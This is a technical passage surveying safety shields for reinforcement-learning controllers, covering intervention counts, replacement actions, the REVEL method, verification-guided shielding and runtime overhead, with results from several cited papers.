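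Some unnecessary interventions are unavoidable when a specification tolerates risk. Suppose a coin toss sends a robot to one of two rooms, each with a safe action and an action that always causes a crash, and the limit on the crash probability is 50%. A policy that crashes in only one room meets the limit, while a policy that crashes in both does not. Each execution reaches only one room, so the shield has no information about what the policy would do in the other. A shield that allows crashes in both rooms permits the unsafe policy, and one that blocks them in either room interferes with an acceptable policy. Heck and colleagues use an example of this kind to prove that no shield can always enforce such a limit and also leave every acceptable policy alone, although the classical shield does both when the limit is zero.

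A low intervention count also doesn't show that the policy performs its task well. *Dynamic Model Predictive Shielding for Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Banerjee, Biswas et al., 2024) compared two shields on a task with an obstacle. Both averaged zero interventions after training, but their returns were −1.8 and 20.2.

Sometimes a shield doesn't intervene because it isn't checking. In *Safety Generalization Under Distribution Shift in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Kwon, Lamp and Feng (2026) built an unverified shield for diabetes treatment that uses a learned model to predict a patient's blood glucose. The predictive check is off between 60 and 80 mg/dL to avoid repeated corrections, although the paper treats values below 70 as too low. The absence of interventions in that range therefore gives no information about the policy.

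### The replacement action

The reward lost to an intervention depends on what the shield does instead. Kim, Corsi and colleagues (2024), in *Realizable Continuous-Space Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, tested a navigation robot without its laser readings, so that it could not see obstacles. It reached the goal in 22% of executions and collided in 78%. A collision shield cut collisions to zero, but success rose only to 40%, because the robot often moved back and forth until time ran out. A rule against repeating recent actions raised success to 47%. Choosing the safe action closest to the robot's own choice raised it to 69%. (About 1% of executions with these last two versions ended in collisions, because the sensors did not cover every direction.)

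Banerjee and colleagues measure this loss as recovery regret. It is the per-step loss from the performance-difference lemma, taken relative to the optimal policy and counted only where the shield acts. Their baseline shield brakes when it intervenes, while their proposed shield plans a few steps ahead to find a safe action that also earns reward. In the hardest task, a robot had to pass through gaps in two rotating walls. The braking shield intervened 239.8 times per execution, and the robot's return was −0.9. The planning shield intervened 24.2 times, and the return was 13.0. Braking kept pushing the robot back outside the first wall, where it soon triggered the shield again. A poor replacement action can therefore increase both the number of interventions and the reward lost at each one.

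### REVEL: updating the shield during training

A fixed shield can also limit what a network learns. Anderson, Verma and colleagues (2020), in *Neurosymbolic Reinforcement Learning with Formally Verified Exploration*, addressed this with REVEL, which updates the shield as training proceeds. It starts from a hand-built safe shield and repeats three steps:

1. Train a network to imitate the shield.
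2. Improve the network by reinforcement learning, with the shield replacing any action that could leave its proven invariant set.
3. Fit a new shield to the improved policy and prove it safe. The shield is piecewise linear, so REVEL never has to verify the network.

Anderson and colleagues compared REVEL on ten tasks with DDPG, a standard algorithm that they trained with a penalty for safety violations, and CPO, which limits the average safety cost. REVEL's proofs rule out violations during training as long as the environment stays within its worst-case model. DDPG and CPO each had violations on eight of the tasks. In a car-racing task, DDPG averaged 4,956 violations per training run and CPO averaged 22. On a pendulum task, DDPG averaged 92 and CPO averaged 9,906.

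This safety usually came with little loss of reward. REVEL matched or beat DDPG on seven tasks, and it beat a version with a fixed shield on four, two of them by a wide margin. In a later comparison, Banerjee and colleagues found that REVEL earned less than their planning shield on all five simple tasks they tested, though its returns varied widely between training runs.

The main drawback was computing time. On eight of the ten tasks, shield updates took an average of 87% of training time. For a robot on a two-dimensional road, the shield updates took 19,492 seconds and the network updates took 1,015.

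Frequent interventions also slow learning. When the shield acts, the outcome doesn't depend on the network's proposed action, so the network learns nothing useful from that step. REVEL's bound on lost performance accordingly grows with the probability of intervention.

### Running the shield only where needed

A shield usually leaves the actions it checks unchanged. In *Verification-Guided Shielding for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Corsi, Amir and colleagues (2024) measured this for five policies that steer a particle around obstacles. The shield replaced 5% to 11% of actions, but checking every action made the system take 31 to 40 times as long to run. Without a shield, the policies' collision rates were only 0.2% to 0.6%, so most of the interventions were probably unnecessary.

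Their method finds out in advance where the network needs no shield:

1. ε-ProVe, the sampling tool described earlier, divides the input space into boxes that appear safe and boxes that contain a violation.
2. The verifier Marabou checks the boxes that appear safe. If it finds a counterexample, it moves the box to the unsafe group.
3. A clustering algorithm merges the unsafe boxes, about 60,000 on average, into a smaller number of larger ones. These may include some safe states, which means extra checks but no loss of safety.
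4. While the policy runs, the system calls the shield only when the input lies in one of the merged boxes.

| | Particle task | Robot navigation |
|---|---|---|
| Share of decisions with the shield active | 29–45% | 1–62% |
| Running time with the shield always on | 31–40× | 4.4–4.8× |
| Running time with the new method | 13–22× | 1.5–3.6× |
| Time saved | 41–65% | 21–71% |

Verification took 1.4 to 2.3 hours per policy for the particle task. Corsi and colleagues skipped it for robot navigation, so the guarantee there is only probabilistic.

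The running time relative to the unshielded policy is roughly

1 + c + a × k,

where c is the cost of checking whether the input lies in an unsafe box, a is the share of decisions with the shield active, and k is the cost of a shield call, each cost relative to one decision by the network. For one navigation policy, k was 3.5 and a was 1.3%, so shield calls alone would give a running time of about 1.05×. The measured time was 1.6×, so most of the remaining overhead probably came from looking up the boxes. Shrinking the unsafe region further would hardly help that policy, but a faster lookup would.

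### Time per decision

A relative overhead can look worse than it is because small networks are fast. If a network takes 0.1 milliseconds per decision, a shield that makes decisions take 40 times as long raises this to 4 milliseconds, well within cart-pole's 20-millisecond control interval. Absolute times are more useful for judging whether a shield is fast enough. In a drone-delivery task, Heck and colleagues' classical shield handled about 2,700 decisions a second, including the simulation, or about 0.4 milliseconds per decision. A shield that kept updating its list of allowed decisions handled about 700 a second, or about 1.4 milliseconds per decision.

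Averages can also hide missed deadlines. Banerjee and colleagues' planner takes 0.4 seconds per step when the shield intervenes, though they expect faster code to reduce this. If a shield with this planner intervened in 1% of cart-pole decisions, planning would add an average of only 4 milliseconds per decision. But when the pole was in danger, each replacement action would arrive 20 control intervals late.
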